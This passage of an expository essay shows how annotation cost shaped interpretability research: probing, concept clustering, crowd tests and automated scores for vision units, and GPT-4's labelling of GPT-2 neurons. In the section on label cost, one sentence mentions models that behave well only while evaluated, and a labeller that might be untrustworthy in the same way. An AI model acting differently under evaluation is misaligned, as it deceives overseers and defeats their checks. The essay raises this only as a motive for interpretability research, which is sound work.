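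The main objection to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure is that it assumes a model's vectors contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. If a probe learned random labels without help from the vectors, it should do equally well whatever vectors it receives, and the paper questions whether it does. The objection seems fair, because the vectors carry information about which word they stand for, and the random task requires nothing else. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorised the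 answers.

Researchers still kept using the test. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both more than twenty times the size of BERT-large. The real labels in that study record whether transplanting an internal state of the model succeeded, so researchers can get them by running the model, without annotators.

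### Concepts that were not in the treebanks

Even a perfectly selective probe can only detect properties that someone has labelled. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, tried to find concepts in the model first and label them afterwards. They ran BERT-base on news text, took the vectors of about 210,000 words, and automatically grouped the vectors in each layer into 1,000 clusters by similarity. People then looked at the words in a cluster, read the sentences they came from, and wrote a label if they saw what the words had in common.

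Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators label only 279 clusters, all from the final layer, because "annotation is an expensive process". Labelling every cluster in all 12 layers with three annotators would have taken 36,000 judgements instead of 837. At 50 cents per judgement, the rate assumed earlier for two minutes' work, this would have cost 18,000 dollars instead of about 420. Both costs are probably too low, since the annotators also had to fit each label into a hierarchy and judge whether neighbouring clusters belonged together.

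The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters meaningful. They used 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning, 11 spelling or other surface features of words, 10 word forms, and only one syntax. For example, one cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring one held decimal numbers used for amounts of money. All of these would get the same part-of-speech label, number. Of the 1,000 clusters in the final layer, 30 percent matched a part of speech. Each of the other sets of grammatical labels the team tried matched fewer than 10 percent.

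The method favoured meaning over grammar, so this is not proof that treebanks had sent researchers looking for the wrong things. The team left out words such as "the" and "of", which mark much of the grammatical structure in English, and a cluster of single words cannot easily show a relation between two words. Still, the annotators found many distinctions that no treebank would have led anyone to test.

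The cost of annotation also changed how the team compared layers. They wrote that a proper comparison would need people to label clusters in each layer. Instead, they used parts of speech and other existing labels, the same categories they had wanted to get away from. Memory, not annotation cost, limited how many words they could cluster, since clustering 200,000 vectors already took about 400 gigabytes.

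*ConceptX* (2022), a platform for the same kind of work, saved some effort by automatically labelling the clusters that matched known grammatical categories. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to do the labelling. It labelled 39,000 clusters from five models, about 140 times as many as the three annotators had. In their evaluation, 90.7 percent of the labels were acceptable. ChatGPT did poorly on clusters based on grammatical relations, so grammar, which had been the cheapest thing to study because of treebanks, became one of the harder things to study with ChatGPT's labels.

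All five models had 12 layers, like BERT-base. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) later applied the clustering approach to BERT, two similar models, and a chat version of Llama 2, which is far larger.

By 2026, labelled text had become so cheap that a program could annotate a model's entire training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that labelled 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text with more than 33,000 concepts. People took part in a study of whether the concepts made sense to them.

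### The same sentences for larger models

Gurnee and colleagues relied on old labels and had no trouble studying models larger than BERT, which suggests that labels did not keep researchers on BERT-sized models. They probed seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family, which EleutherAI built for research. Of the 157 features on their lists, 67 come from one treebank of 281,044 tokens. The paper's text calls this the Penn Treebank, but its table of data sets lists the English Web Treebank, which fits the labels better.

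The other 90 features needed little human labelling. Programs detected capital letters, mathematical notation and programming languages. Records of the European Parliament were already sorted by language, and the public database Wikidata listed the occupations of people mentioned in the text. Paying someone to label each of the 1.3 million neurons in the seven models, again at 50 cents each, would have cost about 660,000 dollars.

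Reusing the labels let Gurnee and colleagues study the effect of model size directly. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one. As models grew, single neurons became better at indicating facts about people, but changed little in how well they indicated parts of speech. They also found neurons that responded to French text. Switching one off raised the smallest model's prediction error on French by 8 percent, but the largest model's by only 0.2 percent.

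Reusing old labels has a limit, because a large model may have separate neurons for several narrower versions of a feature that a small model handles with one, and the labels would not distinguish between them. The researchers also spent much of their own time working out what a neuron did, even after a probe had found it.

| Study | Source of the labels | Concepts covered | Subject models |
|---|---|---|---|
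| Hewitt and Manning | Penn Treebank | one kind of parse tree | ELMo, BERT-base, BERT-large |
| Tenney and colleagues | OntoNotes and three other collections | eight tasks | ELMo, BERT-base, BERT-large |
| Dalvi and colleagues | three annotators | 279 clusters | final layer of BERT-base |
| Mousi and colleagues | ChatGPT | 39,000 clusters | five models with 12 layers |
| Gurnee and colleagues | a treebank, public records and programs | 157 features | seven models, up to 6.9 billion parameters |

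### What annotation limited

The cost of annotation limited the questions and languages this research covered much more than it limited the size of the models. Dalvi and colleagues say they labelled one layer because of the expense, and Mousi and colleagues say that depending on annotated text and human labellers limits both scale and scope. Neither group says that labels kept it from studying a larger model, and neither do the teams that used treebanks. Tenney and colleagues chose BERT for its leading results and typical design, and Hewitt and Manning described ELMo and BERT as popular.

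The timing fits this reading. When ChatGPT made labels cheap, the number of clusters rose about 140-fold and the number of models rose from one to five, but the models stayed the same size. In the same year, Gurnee and colleagues studied models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and took 67 of their 157 features from a treebank older than BERT.

Access and convenience explain the choice of BERT better than the cost of annotation does. Researchers could download its parameters for free and run it with standard software. In early 2019 it was also among the best language models, so they gave up little by studying it. BERT-sized models remained common subjects into the 2020s, even as better models appeared, and by then a shortage of labelled English sentences could hardly have been the reason.

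## Crowd experiments on vision models and the score that replaced them

Researchers can reuse labelled sentences and pictures across networks, but to find out whether people understand a particular unit, they need new judgements for that unit. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues designed a test for vision networks that collects such judgements without anyone writing a label. Participants see pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then predict which of two new pictures activates it more. If they predict well, the examples must have taught them something about what the unit responds to.

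Borowski and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, as did most earlier research of this kind. They compared photographs with synthetic images, which a program adjusts step by step until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. The synthetic images helped people, but no more than photographs did.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to find out whether newer and larger models are easier to understand. One reason to expect that they would be is that a larger network has more units, so fewer of them should have to respond to several unrelated things. Another is that models trained on more pictures make decisions that look more like people's.

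### Choosing between two pictures

The study covered nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million pictures and others from 400 million. One was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. For each model, the experiment went as follows:

1. A program picked 84 units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it.
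2. It ran the model on the ImageNet training pictures and found those that activated each unit most and least.
3. A crowd worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 18 reference images, nine that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme.
4. The worker chose the photograph that went better with the strongly activating set, and rated their confidence in the choice.
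5. Thirty workers did this for each unit. The share of correct answers was the unit's interpretability score, and guessing would give 0.5.

The reference images were photographs in one condition and synthetic in the other. Each worker did at least five practice trials, 40 real trials, and five trials with an obvious answer to catch people who were not paying attention. More than 1,900 people took part.

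The team ran a pilot with its own lab members to measure how much units differ. From this, it calculated that about 86 units per model would be enough to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points between two models, which it considered large enough to matter in practice. Thirty answers per unit keep the uncertainty in each unit's score to about 0.1. The team settled on 84 units because 84 × 30 answers divide evenly among 63 workers doing 40 trials each.

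The calculation doesn't include the number of units in the model, so a sample of 84 units costs the same for a model with 89 million parameters as for one with 6.8 million.

### No easier than GoogLeNet

With photographs as references, workers answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from 2014, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures varied much more, from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate models did not score higher with workers. Synthetic images helped workers less than photographs did for every model the team tried them on.

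Zimmermann and colleagues had made the task as easy as they could by also taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's activations. They repeated the experiment on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. Although a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost any other, accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were synthetic. Units that were easy to understand in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones. The 80 percent result is therefore weak evidence about whether people understand a unit's usual behavior.

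One objection is that the harder task may be unfair. If a unit responds most strongly to one thing and slightly less strongly to another, the reference images show only the first. The team replied that activations tail off smoothly, without the separate peaks one would expect if strong activations formed distinct groups. This only partly answers the objection, because the plotted activations came from 15 units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the networks in the harder task, and a unit could respond to two things without showing two peaks. A better way of explaining units could also change the results, as the team acknowledges.

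### What a sample cost

Workers received $2.79 for each task of 40 real trials, a rate set to target $15 an hour. The 63 tasks for one model in one condition therefore cost about $176, or $2.09 per unit.

The whole experiment cost more than these figures, because the team also paid workers whose answers it rejected. It kept 76,000 answers and rejected another 57,310, for example from workers who missed the obvious trials or finished too quickly. Wages come to about 5,300 dollars for the answers it kept and about 9,300 dollars for all of them. Mechanical Turk's fees brought the total to around 12,000 dollars. Electricity for computing the images cost about 300 dollars.

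According to the paper's appendix, testing every unit was "unfeasible due to the associated financial costs". The table shows how the cost grows from testing a sample of units to testing a whole network. The last column uses a cost of 4.74 dollars per unit, which is based on spreading the 12,000 dollars over the 76,000 usable answers.

| Units tested with photographs | Wages for usable answers | With rejected work and fees |
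|---|---|---|
| 84 units of one model | $176 | $400 |
| All of GoogLeNet, about 7,000 units | $14,600 | $33,000 |

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering GoogLeNet would cost around $25,000, a figure that roughly matches a calculation including wages for rejected work but excluding fees. Sampling a model was cheap, but fully covering even the smallest of the nine would have cost about twice as much as the entire study.

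A sample is enough to compare the averages of two models, but it gives only a rough comparison of layers and cannot identify the units that people find hardest to understand. It is also of little use for training a network to be easier to interpret, because that would require new measurements each time the network changed. The team released its 76,000 usable answers, along with the rejected ones, so that others could build an automatic measure and test it against people.

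### A program that takes the test

Two of the three researchers co-wrote *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which kept the two-picture task but replaced the crowd worker with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two pictures look. DreamSim's makers had adjusted it to match human judgements.

For a picture *q* and a set of reference images *E*, let *s(q, E)* be the average similarity between *q* and the images in the set. Call the strongly activating references *E⁺* and the weakly activating ones *E⁻*. The program computes how much better each of the two new pictures, *q⁺* and *q⁻*, fits the strongly activating set:

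*Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)*

*Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)*

The right answer is *q⁺*, so the task is easy if Δ₊ is much larger than Δ₋. A standard S-shaped function σ, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, converts the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

*p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / α)*

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a unit is the average of *p* over 20 versions of the task with different pictures. The team fitted only one value to the crowd data, the constant α = 0.16, using 5 percent of the units that people had judged. The paper prints α as a multiplier, but it must be a divisor. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could not give a score above about 0.65, but the team reports scores of 0.99.

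Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, *q⁺* has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating references and 0.35 to the weakly activating ones, while *q⁻* averages 0.30 and 0.35. Then Δ₊ is 0.25, Δ₋ is −0.05, and the difference of 0.30 gives a probability of about 0.87. If both pictures resembled both sets equally, the probability would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Checking the program against people

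Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the MIS with the crowd's answers from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 across the models and conditions in that study and 0.80 across individual units. The team estimated that noise in the crowd's score for each unit, which was based on 30 answers, would limit the unit-level correlation to about 0.82 for any measure.

They also ran a new experiment, because a correct prediction is stronger evidence than agreement with old data. They computed the MIS for units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. Then 236 people on Mechanical Turk did the original task. They did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the MIS and human performance across these new units was 0.85. At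 2.79 dollars per person, wages for the experiment would have come to about 660 dollars.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted this kind of check before researchers replace people with a formal measure. But the check covered two convolutional networks, and the earlier data included only two vision transformers. There is therefore less evidence that the score agrees with people on transformers, which make up a good part of the models the team later studied.

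### From 767 units to 70 million

The team then computed the MIS for every unit outside the first and last layers of 835 models, more than 70 million units in total, compared with 767 units in the crowd study. Nearly all the models came from timm, a free library of vision models. Scoring a model took less than an hour on average on one graphics processor, and the whole analysis took about 1,000 processor hours.

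Paying people to test 70 million units at 2.09 dollars each would cost about 146 million dollars, or about 330 million with rejected work and fees. Zimmermann and colleagues put the cost at more than one billion dollars. They probably divided the 12,000 dollars they had spent in 2023 by the 767 units, which gives 15.65 dollars per unit and 1.1 billion for 70 million. But that money paid for testing many units several times, with photographs, synthetic images and different levels of difficulty, whereas the new analysis mainly used photographs at the easiest level. The lower estimates are therefore the fairer comparison, though nobody would have paid even those amounts.

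In 2023, with nine models and photographs as references, the team found no relation between accuracy and interpretability. In the larger analysis of 835 models, those that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately tended to score lower on interpretability, with a correlation of about −0.5. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest.

Measuring every unit also showed why the models differed. The best units had similar scores in most models, but some models had a second group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5 and that people could hardly understand. A sample of 84 units would contain some of these but might be too small to show that they form a separate group.

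Other experiments would have been just as expensive to run with people. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and scored all its units after each of 100 passes through the training pictures. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass and then fell for the rest of training, while the network's accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. They also found that wider layers tend to have more interpretable units. This fits the idea that a unit is easier to understand when it has to detect fewer different things, although wider layers may also differ in other ways.

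### What the score leaves out

The MIS makes the easy version of the task cheap to run, but that version is a lenient test. Since the program can use any pictures, the team also compared the 835 models using less extreme pictures, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. With people, each extra level of difficulty had required another 63 workers per model.

Like CLIP-Dissect, the score depends on earlier human work, because DreamSim learned from people's ratings of which pictures look alike. A unit might respond to something that people can recognise but that has little to do with how similar two pictures look overall, and its score could then be too low.

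Improving the score may require new crowd experiments. The MIS already agrees with the 2023 data almost as closely as the noise allows, so researchers could not use those data to show that a new measure is better. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that developers could build networks that score well but that people still can't understand. Research on automatic scores for written labels gives some reason to worry about this. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate such scores, and proposes four checks against them.

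Other groups have built similar measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces one measure of how clearly a unit's example pictures share a theme and another of how many distinct meanings they contain. It compares its measures with people's judgements in user studies. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) presents automated tests of perception to vision scientists, who face a similar problem with brain cells that respond to several unrelated things.

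### Checking a label against every picture

The two-picture task shows whether people can form some idea of a unit, but it does not test a written label. Oikarinen and colleagues took up that problem in 2025 and asked how well a label describes a neuron's behaviour across a whole collection of pictures, including those that activate it weakly or not at all. Their measure is the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept:

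*ρ = (1/N) × Σ a(x) × c(x)*

The sum runs over all *N* pictures, where *a(x)* is the neuron's activation on picture *x* and *c(x)* records whether people see the concept in it. Both are standardised by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A label that is too broad gets a low score because many pictures show the concept without activating the neuron.

Computing the activations is easy, but people have to judge whether the concept is present. The team paid 6 cents for a task with 15 pictures, or 0.4 cents per picture. At that rate, having three raters judge each of 50,000 pictures costs 600 dollars, the figure per label given earlier. The same amount would pay for testing almost 290 units on the two-picture task.

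Rating only a random sample of the pictures saves money but fails for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 pictures, a random sample of 180 has about an 84 percent chance of containing none of those 50, in which case the correlation cannot be estimated.

Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling instead. They used SigLIP, the model that matches pictures to text, to predict whether each picture shows the concept. They then drew pictures with a probability *q(x)* roughly proportional to the size of *a(x)* × *ĉ(x)*, where *ĉ(x)* is SigLIP's standardised prediction, so the pictures that probably contribute most to the correlation come up most often. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weighted each picture in proportion to 1/(*N* × *q(x)*), so a picture that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. Errors in SigLIP's predictions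 make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The 2026 version of the method also gives every picture some chance of selection, whatever SigLIP predicts.

The other saving comes from how the raters' answers are combined. For a rare concept, even a small error rate produces more false sightings than true ones. Suppose that raters are wrong 23 percent of the time and that a concept appears in 5 percent of pictures. If two of three raters report seeing it, a majority vote would count it as present. Bayes' rule, which weighs the ratings against how common the concept was to begin with, gives

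*0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15*

With a fixed starting probability of 5 percent, the concept is probably absent. If all three raters report it, the probability that it is present rises to 0.66. The team's preferred method replaces the fixed 5 percent with SigLIP's estimate for each picture. If that estimate is 50 percent, two votes out of three raise the probability to 0.77.

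The savings reported for these techniques differ between versions of the paper. The first appeared in 2025, and *Beyond Top Activations* is the revision for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error rate of raters | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from choosing pictures | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from combining ratings | about 5 times | about 3 times |
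| Total saving | about 150 times | about 40 times |
| Pictures per label | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per picture | 2 | 3 |
| Cost per label | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Cost of the study | $720 instead of $108,000 | $2,160 instead of about $90,000 |

The larger sums are what the same accuracy would have cost with random sampling and simpler ways of combining ratings. Rating all 50,000 pictures for each of the study's 1,000 neuron-label pairs would have cost $600,000. The 2026 figures are probably more reliable because the team tested its techniques on ten neurons with 600 pictures each, up from five neurons and 300 pictures in 2025.

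Both versions compared five methods of writing labels, on 100 neurons from one layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from one layer of a vision transformer. The labels from Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, cut down to a single concept, did best, but their correlation with the neurons' activations was only about 0.2. The agent MAIA did no better than simpler methods, perhaps because its labels describe only the strongest activations and are too specific for the rest. MAIA's labels cost $0.65 each to write for ResNet-50 and $1.16 each for the transformer. Checking them cost more, at $2.16 each even after the savings.

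Using SigLIP alone, without raters, gave errors about 15 percent higher than those in the human study. The team considers this a reliable, cheap alternative but still treats human ratings as the standard.

### Many more models, but few much larger ones

Like Oikarinen and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues cited cost as a limit on what they studied, writing in 2023 that they could not test every vision model because experiments on people are expensive. But cost gave them no reason to choose small networks. Testing 84 units of a tenth model with photographs would have added about $400 to a $12,000 bill, whatever the model's size. They could not afford to test all the units of even one network.

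The automatic score changed the number of models studied far more than their size. The largest model in the crowd study has 89 million parameters. The 835 models scored automatically include an extra-large ConvNeXt with about 350 million, roughly four times as many, while the number of models rose more than ninetyfold. For *Beyond Top Activations*, costs fell about fortyfold, but the team kept the same two models as in 2025 and spent three times as much on them, paying for more pictures and more raters.

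Zimmermann and colleagues say they did not test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its developers had not released them. At the 2023 price, testing a sample of 84 units from it would have cost the same 400 dollars.

Software also affected how easily a model could be studied. Earlier researchers had tuned the program that makes synthetic images for GoogLeNet, and its settings worked poorly on other networks, so the 2023 team had to write a procedure that adjusts them for each unit. The team found no method it trusted for making these images for vision transformers, so it tested those models with photographs only. Nearly all the models studied in 2024 came from a single library that anyone can download, and each usually needed no more than an hour on one processor.

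## GPT-2's neurons, labelled by GPT-4 and by players of a game

The automatic score for vision models measures how easy a unit is to understand, but it doesn't describe the unit in words. OpenAI had already automated the writing and testing of labels for a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do both for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They published the results in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 was released and four years after GPT-2.

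OpenAI's project was a direct response to the cost of human labelling. It aimed to replace manual inspection of neurons, which OpenAI considered hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, though the model it studied, GPT-2 XL, has only 1.5 billion.

### Explain, simulate and compare

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 labelled "movies, characters, and entertainment". The method has three steps:

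1. Explain: a program runs GPT-2 on 60,000 passages of 64 tokens each and finds the five that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 receives these passages, with the neuron's activation at every token, and writes a label.
2. Simulate: in a separate prompt, GPT-4 receives only the label and some new passages. It predicts how active the neuron will be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Compare: a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

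GPT-4 gives a probability for each number on the scale, and the prediction is their weighted average:

*s(t) = Σ k × p(k)*

Here *t* is a token, *k* runs from 0 to 10, and *p(k)* is the probability GPT-4 gives *k*. If GPT-4 gives 8 and 10 a probability of one half each, the prediction is 9. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same correlation measure for vision labels, but with people's judgements of whether a concept is present instead of GPT-4's predictions.

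A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict it. The table illustrates this for the film neuron, using invented numbers and one short passage.

| | the | new | film | stars | a | wizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

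The score is 0.72. The predictions based on the label were good for "film", too high for "stars" and too low for "wizard".

A high simulation score shows that a label predicts when the neuron is active, which is different from showing what the neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues had a second measure for that, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard of the two. It puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measures how far the model's predictions of the next token change:

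*ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the neuron's average activation)*

The score is 1 if the replacement makes no difference, and 0 if the simulated activations are no better than a constant. This score takes much more computing, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

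### Mostly poor labels

Most of GPT-4's labels scored badly. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, well under 1 percent of the total, and said most of these were not very interesting. Contractors wrote labels for comparison, and theirs scored higher than GPT-4's.

Scores fell sharply for larger subject models. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, and scores within GPT-2 XL also fell with depth. GPT-4 wrote better labels than smaller models did, and scores rose when the researchers asked it for possible counterexamples and then had it revise the label based on the neuron's activations on them.

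The largest improvement came from labelling combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. The researchers started with a random weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the weights to fit the label better, and repeated the last two steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting combinations in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Both were scored on a more lenient mix of passages than a purely random one. The labels for single neurons were therefore poor partly because of the neurons themselves, and making labels cheaper would not have fixed that.

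### What GPT-4's labels cost

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of OpenAI's work in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. They paid OpenAI about 200 dollars per 1,000 neurons for GPT-4 to write labels with five different prompts. OpenAI's original prompt accounted for 36 percent of the text, so using it alone would cost about 7 cents per label, or 22,000 dollars for all of GPT-2 XL.

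Scoring a label could cost more than writing it. In the summer of 2023, the founder of Neuronpedia, a website for looking up neurons, was paying about 24 cents per score. At that price, scoring one label for every neuron would have added 74,000 dollars, for a total of 96,000. That is not far below the 154,000 dollars estimated earlier for a person to spend two minutes on each neuron. Everyone except OpenAI had to pay OpenAI's retail prices.

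Lee and colleagues brought both costs down. They scored labels with a cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, for about 1.6 cents each. The original prompt for writing labels listed every token next to its activation, which took four times as many tokens as the text alone. Their best version gave the plain text followed by a list of the tokens that strongly activated the neuron, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The shorter prompt also raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 did.

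Even so, the team labelled only 3,880 of the 307,200 neurons in its largest experiment, citing its limited budget. For the human evaluation, five of the paper's authors rated the labels because they thought the task needed too much attention and expertise for crowd workers.

Outsiders faced another obstacle besides money. Simulation requires the model's probability for each possible number, and OpenAI did not release these for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues could pay for GPT-4 to write labels but not to score them.

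### How the bill would grow for a larger model

Atkinson and Feucht put GPT-4 at around 1.75 trillion parameters, an unconfirmed estimate that would make it more than a thousand times the size of GPT-2. No model is a thousand times larger than a frontier model, so a more realistic plan for labelling a frontier model is to use a labeller of the same size.

Under the two-thirds rule derived earlier, the number of neurons grows as the parameter count *N* to the power 2/3. The computing needed to process a token grows in proportion to the size of the model that processes it. If each neuron takes the same number of tokens to label and score, then

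*computing for labelling ∝ N^(2/3) × N = N^(5/3)*

Training compute grows faster, as about *N²*. It is proportional to the number of parameters (*N*) times the amount of training text, and developers who want the best model for a given compute budget increase both at roughly the same rate.

| | Power of *N* | Increase for a model 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2/3 | 100 times |
| Computing per neuron | 1 | 1,000 times |
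| Labelling every neuron | 5/3 | 100,000 times |
| Training | about 2 | 1,000,000 times |

As a share of training, then, labelling shrinks as models grow. To put rough numbers on the share, suppose that each neuron takes 10,000 tokens of labelling and scoring. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training it takes about six. If the developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, then

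*labelling / training = (2 × N × 10,000 × neurons) / (6 × N × 20 × N) = 10,000 × neurons / (60 × N)*

That is 3.4 percent for a model with the size and shape of GPT-2 XL, and 0.34 percent for one a thousand times larger. Lee and colleagues paid roughly 30 dollars per million tokens for GPT-4. At that price, labelling the larger model's 31 million neurons would cost about 9 million dollars, which a company that trains models of that size could probably afford.

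The estimate is crude because many frontier models now use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have more neurons for the same amount of compute. The estimate also assumes that writing or testing a label takes no more text for a neuron in a huge model than for one in GPT-2, which is optimistic given how the scores fell.

Trust was another reason to want a smaller labeller. Bills and colleagues hoped eventually to detect models that behaved well only while being evaluated, but a labeller as capable as its subject might be untrustworthy in the same way. According to The Decoder, they hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could do the labelling. If the labeller stayed the same size, the cost would grow only as fast as the number of neurons.

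### An audit of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring labels more thoroughly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence, and the team recorded whether the neuron activated. In the other direction, they searched a large collection of text for words that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the label. The team checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones. The results give two measures:

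*precision = examples that fit the label and activate the neuron / examples that fit the label*

*recall = examples that fit the label and activate the neuron / examples that activate the neuron*

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, meaning that a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the examples that fit its label, and the label left out half of the examples that did activate it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, activated on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

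Such labels can still get high simulation scores, because OpenAI's score used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can only show up if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a fraction *n* of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

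*1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n*

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5 percent, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half the years it names. The test was both cheap and lenient because it used only ten passages. Crowd workers' checks of vision labels were cheap and lenient for a similar reason, since they used only a unit's strongest images.

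The recall figure may slightly understate the quality of the labels. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest examples. A label could therefore describe a neuron's strong activations well and still have low recall. This doesn't explain the low precision, because a neuron for days of the week should activate at least weakly on "Thursday".

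They also tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's output. Suppose GPT-2 receives "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replace some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. The team ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words. Neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones, except for a small advantage on numbers. Neurons chosen by activity, which requires no labels, had far more effect.

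Many labels are also too vague to be proved wrong. More than 30 percent of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to know which foods count as "related to" pizza. Huang and colleagues accept that the labels can help researchers explore ideas, but warn against basing decisions on them. A set of 307,200 labels of this quality is useful for finding neurons worth studying closely, but that closer study is still expensive.

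### The Neuronpedia game

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 and tried to get labels from the public for free. He built it as a game in which players saw the passages that most activated a neuron and could vote for an existing label, often GPT-4's, or write a new one. The first round covered layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Later versions had pixel art, a leaderboard and a shop that sold hats.

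The players were unpaid, but the site scored each new label with OpenAI's method, which cost about 24 cents a label, and Lin was paying for this out of his own savings. So he limited players to three new labels a day, and later raised the limit to ten. Some players complained that the limit stopped them just as they were getting into the game. One suggested dropping the automatic score after the first few labels and relying on votes.

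By the end of the test period, players had written over 3,000 labels, and more than half of them beat GPT-4's on OpenAI's own score. This is limited evidence that people label neurons better, because players could see the existing label and vote for it if they liked it, so they had most reason to write their own where GPT-4 had done badly. The score was also flawed, as Lin pointed out. For a neuron that responds to "cat" only after a colour, the label "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than the correct one.

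Even if every label had been for a different neuron, 3,000 labels would cover only 8 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small, or nearly all of one layer. By the time the game closed in early 2024, the total had passed 10,000 labels, enough to cover at most 27 percent of the same model. GPT-2 XL has more than eight times as many neurons as GPT-2 small.

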